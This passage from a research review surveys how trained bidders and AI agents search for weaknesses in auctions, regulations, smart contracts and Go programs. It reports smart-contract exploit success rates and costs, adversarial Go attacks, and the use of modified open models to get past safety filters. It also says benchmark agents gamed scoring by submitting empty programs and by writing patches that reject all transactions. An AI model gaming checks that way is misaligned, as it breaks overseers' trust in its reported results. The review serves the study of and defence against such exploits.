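The FCC bought the rights in a descending clock auction. Suppose two stations in one city compete for the only channel left. Station A's licence is worth $50 million to it, and station B's is worth $30 million. The FCC offers each a price that falls round by round. When the price drops just below $50 million, A refuses it and keeps broadcasting. There is now no room for B, so B's price freezes and B receives about $50 million for going off the air. B's own value did not affect the price, so B had no reason to exaggerate it.

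For an owner with one station and no other option, honest bidding is an obvious choice in the technical sense that the worst result of bidding honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. This no longer holds in the actual auction, where stations on the desirable UHF channels could accept a smaller payment and move to a less desirable VHF channel. Nobody knows an equilibrium for that version. Newman and colleagues assumed that every station would still pick its most profitable option in each round.

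They used two models of what the stations were worth. One, from the economics literature, was based on cash flow, station sales and other business data. The other was fitted to the bids the FCC published two years after the auction. They ran paired simulations that held the stations' values fixed and changed one rule at a time. The table shows the average effect of each change on what the FCC paid and on the value lost when stations went off the air. These results come from simulations that included the VHF channels, except where the change removed them.

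| Change to the design | Values from business data | Values from bids |
|---|---|---|
| Leave VHF channels out | cost +23%, value lost +5% | cost +32%, value lost +12% |
| Start with too high a target and lower it in stages, as the FCC did, instead of starting at the final target | cost +50%, value lost +26% | cost +19%, value lost +14% |
| Offer every station the same starting price, instead of the FCC's formula based on audience and interference | cost nearly +50%, value lost +25% | cost −12%, value lost −6% |

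The results for the VHF channels and the staged target hold under both models, but the ranking of the pricing formulas depends on which model is right. Station owners with small audiences had fought the audience part of the formula, which lowered their offers. Simulation could not settle the argument without better information about values, even with more computing.

The staged target was a flaw in the design. The FCC first tried to clear 126 MHz of spectrum, and by the end of the first round of bidding it already owed more than $50 billion to stations whose prices had frozen. Bidding continued for a month until the bill reached $86 billion, and wireless carriers then offered $23 billion. Newman and colleagues propose selling to the carriers first and stopping the purchase as soon as its cost exceeds the carriers' offers. In simulations without VHF, this increased both cost and value loss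 by no more than about 1% compared with an auction given the right target in advance.

Computing power did matter to the auctioneer, because before lowering a station's price, the FCC's software had to check whether that station could still fit on the remaining channels, an NP-complete problem. Replacing the FCC's specially built program with the best off-the-shelf alternative raised average costs by 22% to 45%. Giving the special program much more time per problem changed average results by only about 1%.

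All of these findings depend on honest bidding, and the auction's records give some reason to doubt it. Only 52% of bids to move to a low VHF channel succeeded, and only 13% of bids to move to a high one. A station that wanted such a channel might have done better by asking for it before current prices made the move worthwhile. The simulation also treats each station as a separate bidder, so it can't represent owners who held back some of their stations to raise the price of the rest. An earlier study by Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues modeled such owners, but it covered at most 8% of the UHF stations at a time and skipped some of the checks on whether stations would fit.

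A rough calculation shows why nobody has trained strategic bidders on the full auction. The VHF comparison took about one processor-year. If it consisted of 200 simulated auctions, as 50 samples for each design and value model imply, each auction took nearly two processor-days. Training a single bidder on 100,000 such auctions would take about 500 processor-years, or under three weeks on 10,000 processors, which a large company could afford. But that would produce only one strategy against honest rivals, and finding an equilibrium would require retraining many bidders repeatedly.

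### Larger games and weaker checks

In a December 2025 review of learning-based methods, Jalili Shani and colleagues concluded that these methods still could not handle realistic spectrum auctions. This is one reason the team assumed straightforward bidders in its study of Canada's 3800 MHz sale. They describe recent work by Alexandre Pacaud and colleagues that tested strategies in auctions with three bidders and nine items. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints* (2023), Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux explain that beyond very small auctions, a computer can explore only a small part of the tree of possible bids. Their method samples promising lines of play until a set amount of time or memory runs out.

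A single informed participant has an easier problem. *Dynamics of multidimensional Simple Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a bidder has perfect information and faces straightforward rivals who regard the lots as substitutes, its best strategy is to choose one lot and keep bidding on it. The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of Australia's 2017 spectrum auction. Real bidders do not have perfect information, but the result shows how much a reliable forecast of rivals can shorten the search.

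In *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions*, Nelson, Stanick and colleagues (2026) studied an auction small enough to check every deviation exactly. One item is for sale, and bidders pay a fee each time they stay in, as they might in an auction run on a blockchain. The seller can refund some of these fees. For two bidders and low fees, the researchers proved that refunding only the fee for the last decision earns the seller the most among the schedules they compared. They then trained groups of two, three or four simulated bidders under several schedules. In 141 of 150 cases, the trained bidders stayed in at rates within five percentage points of the theory's predictions. The other nine cases all had four bidders and no refunds.

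They then used the trained bidders to choose a refund rule for a case where they had no theorem. In an auction with four bidders, higher fees and larger price steps, they tested 625 refund schedules with ten training runs each. The best one refunded half the fee in the second round and a quarter in the third, and earned about 4% more than no refunds. Refunding only the last decision had been best with two bidders and low fees, but here it earned practically nothing extra. As in d'Eon and colleagues' experiments, a rule that did best in a small auction lost its advantage in a larger one, although these researchers too had changed more than the number of bidders.

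Nelson and colleagues also caution that their measure averages over the whole auction. The average gain from deviating can be small despite a large mistake in a rare situation, and a participant who knows about the mistake may be able to steer the auction towards that situation.

In larger games, researchers replace the exact check with a search by a trained bidder. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) simulates takeover auctions, in which rival companies bid over three rounds for control of a firm. The game has about ten million histories, too many for exact calculation. A new bidder trained against the learned strategies gained 0.004 or less on average, compared with 0.083 against a naive bidder who doesn't shade its bids. In smaller games, the estimates came close to the exact answer. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), which uses the same kind of check, describes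 finding a guaranteed upper bound on such gains as an open problem.

The small-game comparison offers only limited reassurance, because ALGnet's search also agreed with exhaustive checks in small auctions and then missed half the regret in larger ones. In the takeover study, the test strategies mixed equilibrium play with random bidding, and their mistakes may be easier to find than those that remain after long training. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes the same test for simulations of electricity markets. A regulator relying on it would also need to know how hard the newly trained agent had searched.

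In some simpler settings, it is possible to prove an upper bound on how much a bidder could gain by deviating. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, solved a simplified version of a series of auctions, then proved such a bound for the original version. The bound covers infinitely many types and histories, although in practice it has to be approximated.

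Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, avoid the growth in game size by treating bidders as interchangeable. The bound on the resulting error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of bidders, so quadrupling the number of bidders halves it. This could suit markets with thousands of similar buyers, but it may be a poor fit for a spectrum auction, which might have ten bidders, from national carriers to local firms, with very different resources and plans.

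Paul Tosta and colleagues trained the seller instead of the bidders. Their program chooses prices that reveal as much as possible about bidders' values, so that the auction ends in fewer rounds. In a one-item test with three possible pairs of values, it learned to open with a price that had a 35% chance of ending the auction at once, rather than one with a 40% chance. It could use the bidders' answers to the first price to work out what to charge next. It needed 1.65 rounds on average, against 1.85 for an earlier method. In standard test auctions, it also chose prices 300 to 900 times faster, not counting training. The simulated bidders always answer honestly and want one package each, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work in large spectrum auctions. Bidders have a reason to answer falsely when the seller infers so much from their early answers, and the experiments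 do not test this.

### Software that bids for real

In 2024, D'Eon and colleagues expected no near-term interest in "superhuman" bots that bid without human oversight in complex, high-stakes auctions. Companies would be risking their future on software facing unfamiliar opponents in a new setting. The stakes remain high. The FCC (2026) reported more than $3.5 billion in winning bids for 200 licences when it closed its AWS-3 auction in June 2026.

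No program is publicly known to have bid unattended in a national spectrum auction. Researchers have tried language models in much smaller spectrum markets. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Bidding Agents in Repeated HetNet Auction*, studied them in repeated auctions within a mobile network. In *BLAST* (2026), simulated agents trade spectrum through a blockchain and estimate a bid's chance of winning from the public record of past bids.

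Automated bidding is further along in online commerce. According to *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), developers are building language-model agents to bid, price and negotiate there, increasingly with models that reason before they act. These agents choose bids for a keyword, a campaign or an expensive listing, so they can spend seconds on each decision. Companies often buy these agents from vendors, and can read an agent's reasoning but not replace its model.

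The forecast about unattended bots is weak evidence of how thoroughly spectrum bidders can search for strategies, because staff can enter every bid by hand and still follow a playbook that trained agents helped write. Bidding teams have traditionally based their playbooks on a few mock auctions and pen-and-paper analysis of simplified problems.

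## Benchmarks: language-model agents looking for loopholes in regulations and smart contracts

In the auction experiments, simulated bidders could choose only among moves that a researcher had coded. A language model can read a rule and propose plans that nobody listed in advance, so a designer can use one on a bankruptcy statute or a tax code, where no one could write out every possible move. To measure how well a model searches, researchers usually take rules whose loopholes people have already found and calculate recall, the share of those loopholes that the model finds.

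### Old rules with the amendments taken out

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 32 real rule systems, including US rules on share sales by company insiders, bankruptcy, generic drugs and government procurement, as well as airline ticket contracts and the salary cap of the National Basketball Association (NBA). They collected known loopholes, and the amendments that closed them, from news reports, forums and policy documents. They then reopened the loopholes by removing the amendments, which they kept as an answer key.

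Each rule became a small simulated world. The model under test sees the text of the rule, its own role, a list of constraints and a table of points. In a world about social media, for example, it earns one point per 1,000 views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends its account. It does not see the list of possible actions or the formulas that link actions to results, and nothing in the prompt asks for a loophole. Each round of training has four steps:

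1. The model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes six plans in plain language.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from the hidden list, applies the formulas and adds up the points.
3. Each plan earns a reward, and training shifts the model towards plans with above-average rewards.
4. Gemini turns each successful loophole into a new constraint that forbids it, and the next round begins.

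A plan that breaks a constraint earns nothing. Any other plan earns

reward = e + q

where e is 1 if the plan scores more points than every plan from earlier rounds and 0.5 if it does not, and q is its rank within the group of six, scaled from 0 to 1. The extra half point for a new record gives the model a reason to keep looking after the constraints have closed its earlier plans. Ten rounds produce 60 plans per rule.

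Liu and colleagues scored the results by having Gemini compare the plans with every removed amendment and classify whether they concerned the same weakness. They checked 100 of these classifications by hand. Two annotators agreed on 83, a third settled the rest, and Gemini matched the final human label on 93. Of the seven errors, three were false matches, in which the plan merely did what the amendment required, and four were missed matches, in which the plan depended on something the amendment rules out without naming.

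The researchers also spent the same 60 plans in three ways that involve no training.

| Method | Amendments recovered | Plans that matched an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model writes 60 plans at once | 54% | 84% |
| Untrained model sees each new constraint as it appears | 43% | 79% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters the best plans | 53% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% |

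After reinforcement learning, the model recovered 61.25% of the amendments. Liu and colleagues base their statement that a model can recover over half of them on this result. But the model had already recovered 53.75% before training, without any feedback, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. Four other open models recovered between 46% and 52% after the same training.

The scoring also gives broad plans a lot of credit. On average, the first successful plan in each training run matched 44% of the rule's amendments. In the airline environment, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments. A regulator who read that plan would have a good list of things to investigate, but not nine separately worked-out loopholes.

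### The 39% that the search missed

A regulator who had run this search before launch and closed every loophole it found would have left 39% of the known loopholes open, or about four in a rule with ten. A participant needs only one open loophole, and if the search had an independent 61% chance of finding each of the ten, it would find them all less than 1% of the time.

The model still missed known loopholes after longer searches. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five rules, which gave 600 plans per rule. The model found the loopholes behind 80% of the amendments for procurement and credit cards, 70% for drug patents and airline tickets, and 30% for the NBA salary cap. For drug patents, it found 64 distinct loopholes but still missed three of the ten known ones, assuming the usual ten amendments per rule. Many of the automatically written constraints also blocked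 a plan's wording but not its mechanism.

The 61% recall probably overstates the share of loopholes that the search would find in a new rule. The answer key contains only loopholes that someone noticed and a rule-maker chose to close. These are unlikely to be a random sample of all loopholes, because those that people find easily are probably also easier for a model to find, and people will have written about them.

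Recall also doesn't increase when a model finds a new loophole. After the researchers dropped near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's plans matched no amendment. Some of these may be real loopholes that regulators never noticed, and others may be nonsense. Only an expert in the field could tell which, so Liu and colleagues describe the output as hypotheses for experts to check.

The model is a poor judge of which plans are loopholes. When the researchers asked it whether its own successful plans were exploitative, it flagged 37% of them on average, with wide variation between fields. It was good at spotting plans that raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but bad at spotting loopholes in procedure or in how several institutions interact. A regulator therefore cannot save expert time by having the model pick out the suspicious plans. A company that asks an AI agent for the most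 profitable lawful plan may also use a loophole without anyone there realising it.

Raising penalties and relying on models to refuse both did little to prevent loophole-seeking. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the points table by up to 20, which delayed the first loophole but barely changed recall. The models often refused when asked bluntly to hack the system, but they almost never refused when the prompt asked only for a high score.

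### Were the answers in the training data?

The loopholes in the answer key were all public knowledge before Alibaba trained the model, so it may have remembered them. The untrained model's strong score fits that explanation, as does a pattern in the drug-patent environment, where the model found loopholes in the order in which the United States dealt with them. The earliest corresponded to a 2003 law, the next to a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones to bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that searching for reward follows the same path as real reform and then goes further. But a model trained on histories of drug-patent policy could produce the same sequence from memory.

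They did test rules that no model can have read about. GPT-5.1 wrote 20 environments with planted loopholes, which people then checked, and rewrote each one in an invented setting, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, with the logic unchanged. The untrained model found 44% of the planted loopholes in the realistic versions and 61% in the invented ones, so it does not need to remember a particular institution to find a flaw in its rules. But the planted flaws belonged to ten familiar types that a model could recognise, such as rules with a sharp threshold or targets that people can meet on paper. The model trained with reinforcement learning found only 52% in the invented settings, so the advantage of training disappeared here too.

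Training on the 32 historical rules seems to have taught the model something general. Its best saved version beat models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points, although picking the best version afterwards exaggerates the gap.

None of this shows how much of the 61% came from memory. A clean test would use loopholes that came to light after the model's training data ended, but Liu and colleagues did not run one. This matters to a designer because a new rule has no history for a model to remember.

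### Tax schemes and planted errors in statutes

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) wrote a selection of company and tax laws as formal logic. A conventional program, which has no memory of past schemes, then explored ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda. Every complete structure earned the same revenue before tax, so under a tax system without loopholes they should all have kept about the same profit. Instead, profits differed in sharp steps, and the most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law.

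Another program then learned a description of the most profitable structures. This description captured the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020. It had a reported precision of 0.833 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.743. These scores imply a recall of 0.67, so the description missed about a third of the structures it should have covered.

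The researchers chose the scheme first and then formalised laws relevant to it, so the result shows that a search can reassemble a known scheme from its parts. This is easier than finding one in a whole tax code. The main obstacle to going further was translating law into logic, which even the larger language models they tried did not do well enough.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) gave language models the relevant legal texts directly. No model consistently produced workable tax strategies from them, but OpenAI's o1-preview generated one that appears to be both workable and new, which a recall test would not have credited.

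*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested models in the designer's role. A legal zero-day, a term borrowed from computer security, is a previously unknown flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as someone points it out and takes weeks or months to repair. The paper's main example is from 2017, when Australians realised that a clause in force since 1901 disqualified members of Parliament who held a second citizenship. The Deputy Prime Minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

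Lawyers spent three to ten hours on each test case, making a small, plausible-looking change that broke a real statute. For example, they might narrow a definition so that the law no longer covered some conduct. The model received both versions of the statute, with instructions to review the change for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel before it took effect. The version of *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* in the journal *AI and Ethics* (Diakopoulos, 2026) has nine such puzzles, from Australia, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil.

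| Model | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0% |
| o3 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% |
| o4-mini | 1.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10%, the best score, is nine correct answers in 90, from ten attempts at each of nine puzzles. Every model failed every attempt at the same four puzzles, and the success rate on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. With so few puzzles, the ranking means little, and the 95% margin of error on Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is 13.5 percentage points either way.

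These scores are far below Liu and colleagues' 61%, but the tasks differ. Each puzzle has one right answer, and finding it means following a definition through the whole act. Liu and colleagues' method allows 60 plans and counts every amendment that any of them touches. A legislative drafter's job is closer to the puzzles, because if one review in ten identifies the real flaw, the drafter has to read all ten without knowing which is right.

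Sadler and Sherburn also tested models from spring 2025, without tools or internet access, so their results are weak evidence of what a current agent could do. The shortened statutes may have made the puzzles easier than real legislation. But real legal systems may contain many flaws, and a model gets credit here only for finding the one that the lawyer planted.

### Rules that execute themselves

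Smart contracts allow a stricter test. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. It might run an exchange, make loans or distribute fees, and it often holds its users' money. The program is the mechanism and its developer is the designer. The code carries out every valid request automatically, so payments follow the rule as written, with no court or regulator reviewing them first.

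For someone looking for exploits, this removes most of the guesswork. A participant can copy the contract and all its balances onto a private computer and test strategies there until one makes money. Researchers can do the same and measure success in dollars, whereas tests on regulations need a judge to decide whether a plan counts as a success. Losses from real attacks are large. Balancer, a blockchain exchange, lost more than $120 million in a single attack in November 2025.

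In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study from Anthropic and the research training programme MATS that tested AI agents on 405 smart contracts attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw in a copy of the contract and write a working exploit, and each model had eight attempts per contract. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

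The researchers then tested the models only on contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, a check missing from the study of regulations. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of 20. Memory of past incidents therefore cannot explain most of the success.

*Beyond Detection* (2026) suggests how much of the models' success comes from running and revising their exploits. It tested models on a different set of contracts, and they had to write each exploit in one go, without running or revising it. The best model, GPT-5.1, succeeded 34% of the time. It solved 73% of the arithmetic flaws but only 13% in a class that needs a more complicated sequence of steps.

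Newer models do better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the benchmark in May 2026 with 12 exploits reported after every tested model's training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, earning $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months, compared with every 1.3 months in the December study.

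The dollar totals depend heavily on a few high-value contracts. In the December study, two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the value. The share of contracts exploited is a steadier measure of search skill. It has risen from 2% to 56% to 100% in about a year and a half, although the latest test used only a few contracts, which differed from the earlier ones.

### A scan of 2,849 new contracts

Every contract in those tests had a flaw, but a designer checking a new mechanism cannot assume there is one. So Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on contracts with no known flaws. They started from 9.4 million contracts that developers launched on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 with public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 at stake. Each agent had one attempt per contract.

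Both agents found two unknown flaws, worth $3,694 together. The scan with GPT-5 cost $3,476 in fees for the use of the model.

| GPT-5's scan | |
|---|---|
| Average cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Average cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

An attacker would barely have broken even, but this is close to a worst case because a real attacker could skip unpromising contracts. The number of tokens (units of text) that Claude models needed for a successful exploit also fell by roughly two-thirds over four generations. In the data behind a later benchmark, CyberChainBench, the median attack took $49,000, enough to pay for 40,000 scans at GPT-5's price.

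The costs in the same table are more favorable to a developer, who has only one contract to check and pays $1.22 for one attempt, or about $10 for eight. The participant has to pay for the thousands of scans that find nothing.

The scan has no recall figure because nobody knows how many flaws the 2,849 contracts contained. The agreement between the two agents could mean that they found everything of value or that they share blind spots. A later test suggests that blind spots are common. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) checks EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. The paper tested 26 combinations of model and supporting software on 120 flaws that human auditors had found in contests. The best combination found 47.5% of the flaws. In one project, all 26 missed both flaws, and the strongest agent marked the affected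 part of the code as secure.

Peng and colleagues also collected 22 attacks that took place after every model in their test had been released. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. Five agents had six hours per case, and none produced a profitable exploit for any of the 22. Two and a half months later, Mythos Preview exploited 12 out of 12.

The stronger model explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since weaker agents had exploited over half of the newest contracts in the December study. Those agents began with a million units of the blockchain's currency and had eight attempts, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had one attempt and had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. A designer who tests a contract with an agent in a poor set-up can easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safe.

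### Finding, exploiting and patching as separate skills

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, measured three skills on 541 real attacks from 2020 to 2026:

- **Finding.** The agent receives only the contract's address. It must name the faulty function and which of five types of flaw it contains, and scores only if both are right.
- **Exploiting.** The agent is told the function and the type, and must write an exploit. Its score is its profit as a share of the real attacker's, up to 100%. This task used 200 cases.
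- **Patching.** The agent also receives the record of the real attack. Its new version of the code must stop that attack and still process past legitimate transactions correctly. Only 94 cases could serve for this task.

| Agent's model | Finding | Exploiting | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% ($1.30) | 43.7% ($2.39) | 23.4% ($2.31) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% ($0.59) | 42.3% ($4.45) | 21.3% ($4.92) |
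| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% ($1.77) | 20.2% ($14.92) | 1.1% ($21.86) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% ($0.05) | 36.6% ($0.37) | 7.4% ($0.59) |

The figures in brackets are the average cost per case. More expensive models did not reliably score better. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, came within about seven points of GPT-5.5 at exploiting for less than a sixth of the price. Huang and colleagues list GPT-5.2's patching score as 24.5% in one place and 17.5% in another. Their summary gives the best patching score as 23.4%, which fits 17.5% but not 24.5%.

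Patching had the lowest scores even though the agents received the most help with it. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack in 48% of cases, but in about half of those its patch also broke something legitimate users relied on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 99% of the attacks, but with patches that shut out almost everyone. Patching and exploiting scores are not exactly comparable, because patches are scored all or nothing, exploits earn partial credit, and the cases differ.

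The agents also exploited the benchmark. An early scoring rule gave 0.3 points to any exploit program that compiled, and agents collected the points by submitting empty programs. Another early rule rewarded any patch that stopped the attack, and agents wrote patches that rejected every transaction. Huang and colleagues found these problems by watching the agents and then changed the rules, much as a mechanism designer would in a pre-launch search.

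Memorized training data probably raised the scores for finding flaws. Opus 4.7 found 36.3% of the flaws in attacks from before 2025 but only 20.9% in attacks from 2025 or later, while its exploiting score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues assume that no model's training data reached 2025. That looks wrong, because Xiao and colleagues put the cutoff for Opus 4.5, an older model, at June 2025. Scores on contracts the models had not seen in training may therefore be even lower.

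### Do the same agents serve defenders equally well?

Xiao and colleagues argue that the agents that exploit flaws can also patch them, and urge defenders to start using these agents. Diakopoulos likewise recommends that governments run language models on existing laws and new drafts.

The evidence favors developers in the search before launch. They can run the same agents on the same code as an attacker, and can do so first. They can also tell the agents what each function is for. In EVMbench, GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% with a hint about the faulty mechanism, and to 95.8% with more detailed hints, though developers cannot give such hints about a flaw that nobody has found.

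Attackers can check their results more easily than developers can. An attacker runs the exploit on a copy of the blockchain and sees whether it makes a profit, so a wrong idea wastes only computing time. A developer receives a list of suspected flaws and has to check each one. Peng and colleagues point out that neither their test nor EVMbench counts false alarms, and that an agent that reports 20 flaws, of which only three are real, may create more work than it saves. Developers can avoid much of this checking by requiring a working exploit with every report, but then they will not hear about flaws that the agent can find but cannot yet exploit.

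Safety filters can also hinder defenders. GPT-5.1 refused 51% of the requests for exploits in *Beyond Detection*, and Huang and colleagues needed special access to run some models without filters. An attacker can avoid filters by modifying an open model. But a company can favor defenders by giving its strongest model to a selected group of them first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Evidence on whether agents can repair flaws is mixed. In EVMbench, GPT-5.2 wrote a successful patch 90.2% of the time when told which mechanism was broken, and EVMbench concluded that finding the flaw was the hard part. In CyberChainBench, agents given the function, the type of flaw and the attack itself still failed more than 75% of the time. Part of the difference may come from how the patches were checked. EVMbench ran each project's own tests, while CyberChainBench replayed real transactions, which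 can expose side effects that a project's tests miss. A failed patch matters less before launch, because the developer can drop the faulty feature or delay the launch.

After launch, the designer may be unable to act at all. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench were designed to let the owner replace the code. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) adds that owners are often pseudonymous and have no channel for reports of flaws. Legislatures can amend a law, but Sadler and Sherburn note that the process is often lengthy.

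In the scan of new contracts, Xiao and colleagues could not find any way to contact the developer about one of the two flaws. Four days after their agents discovered the flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

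## Repeated-play experiments: what happens when each side answers the other

A designer who finds an exploit repairs the rule and publishes the new version. Participants then search again, and the repair helps them by showing where the weakness was and how the designer tried to close it. The designer's earlier tests covered the old version, so they are weaker evidence about the new one, which can withstand every known exploit and still fail the next search.

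Researchers study repeated play by freezing one side, training an opponent to beat it, repairing the frozen side and training another opponent. They have run a long series of such rounds in the board game Go.

### Attacks on a Go program

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is stronger than the best human players. Before each move, it can search ahead through a chosen number of positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs against a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's internal values. The frozen copy resembles a published rule because an attacker can practice against it in private without limit.

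Training their first attacker took about 0.1% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while behind on points, which let the attacker end the game and win. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But when they ran the same training method against the repaired program, the new attacker found a different flaw. It formed a small group of stones, let KataGo surround them, and then encircled the surrounding ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often just one move before.

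KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from these "cyclic" positions. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued the contest until May 2024 in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the table, "computing" means the total computation used to train the attacker, as a share of that used to train KataGo.

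| KataGo version | Repairs so far | Attacker's computing | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 0.1% | no search | 99.9% |
| June 2022 | ban on early passing | 10% | 4,096 | 96% |
| May 2023 | five months of practice on cyclic positions | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | a year of such practice | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | a year of such practice | 6% | 512 | 91% |
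| May 2024 | practice on both December 2023 attacks as well | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |

The 10% is a later estimate by Tseng and colleagues, and the original paper gave 14%. The attack that won 91% of games was a new kind that got KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions would stop it from recapturing. Extra search helped KataGo more against this attack than against the cyclic ones. The last attacker in the table still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

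None of the attackers plays Go well, and amateurs beat the original ones, but the attackers' strategies are easy to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Similarly, one participant in a market could pay for the search and others could copy the result.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

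Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks on KataGo. They trained it against the latest attacker in 18% of its practice games and against itself in the rest, then trained the attacker against the retrained KataGo. They repeated this nine times. When searching 256 positions per move, each retrained KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had practised on.

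The ninth attacker still won 59% of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 positions per move, and 42% at 65,536. The attacker had used 26% as much computing as the defender. The researchers then trained a separate attacker that had never met the intermediate defenders. It used 5% of the defender's computing and won 81% of games at 512 positions per move.

These shares make attacking look less compute-intensive than it was, because most of the defender's computing went into first learning Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day. The separate attacker took about 1,400 GPU-days, or about a fifth as much.

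Within the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new weaknesses took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders to repair known ones. A designer who copied this method would use nearly all of the computing budget on search. The repairs also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the original version won 66% of games against the hardened one.

The separate attacker's results also show how a designer can misread a failed search. Its win rate levelled off at 4% against a defender searching 4,096 positions per move. A researcher who stopped there might have judged the defender nearly safe at that setting, even though the ninth attacker won 59% there.

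Changing the design of KataGo's neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the whole board at once. A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. They suspect that learning from self-play is the common cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

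The attacks did become harder to train. Retraining the cyclic attacker in 2023 took more computing for each percentage point of win rate than the original attack had. Wang, Gleave and colleagues thought that if KataGo trained far more on such positions, beating it might take an impractical amount of computing. The later rounds did not settle whether this is true.

All these results concern programs from 2022 to 2024. Newer work in other games has mostly tested frozen players against newly trained opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for the fighting game Street Fighter and found that existing training methods still struggled to produce players that were hard to exploit. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-playing programs that were closely matched in direct play differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it, though the researchers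 trained only one such opponent per program. A designer who compares two rules by ordinary play could miss a gap like this.

### Language models against an opponent trained for profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in four economic games. Two players exchanged free-form messages and offers for up to ten turns. In the first game, they could split 100 units, and each had a private cost of 30. In the second, they bid in a first-price auction for an item worth 30 to each. In the third, they could trade an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 80 to the buyer. In the fourth, they could jointly fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each, and both got their money back if their contributions fell short.

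The opponent was always GPT-5.2, and the targets were six models, including GPT-5.2 itself. A program wrote variants of the opponent's instructions, tried them against the target, and kept the four with the highest profit, the only measure of success. It then wrote three variants of each and repeated the process for five rounds, so it tried at most about 60 sets of instructions. The researchers did not retrain the opponent's network. The table shows the range of average profits across the six targets.

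| Game | Most the two sides can earn together | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
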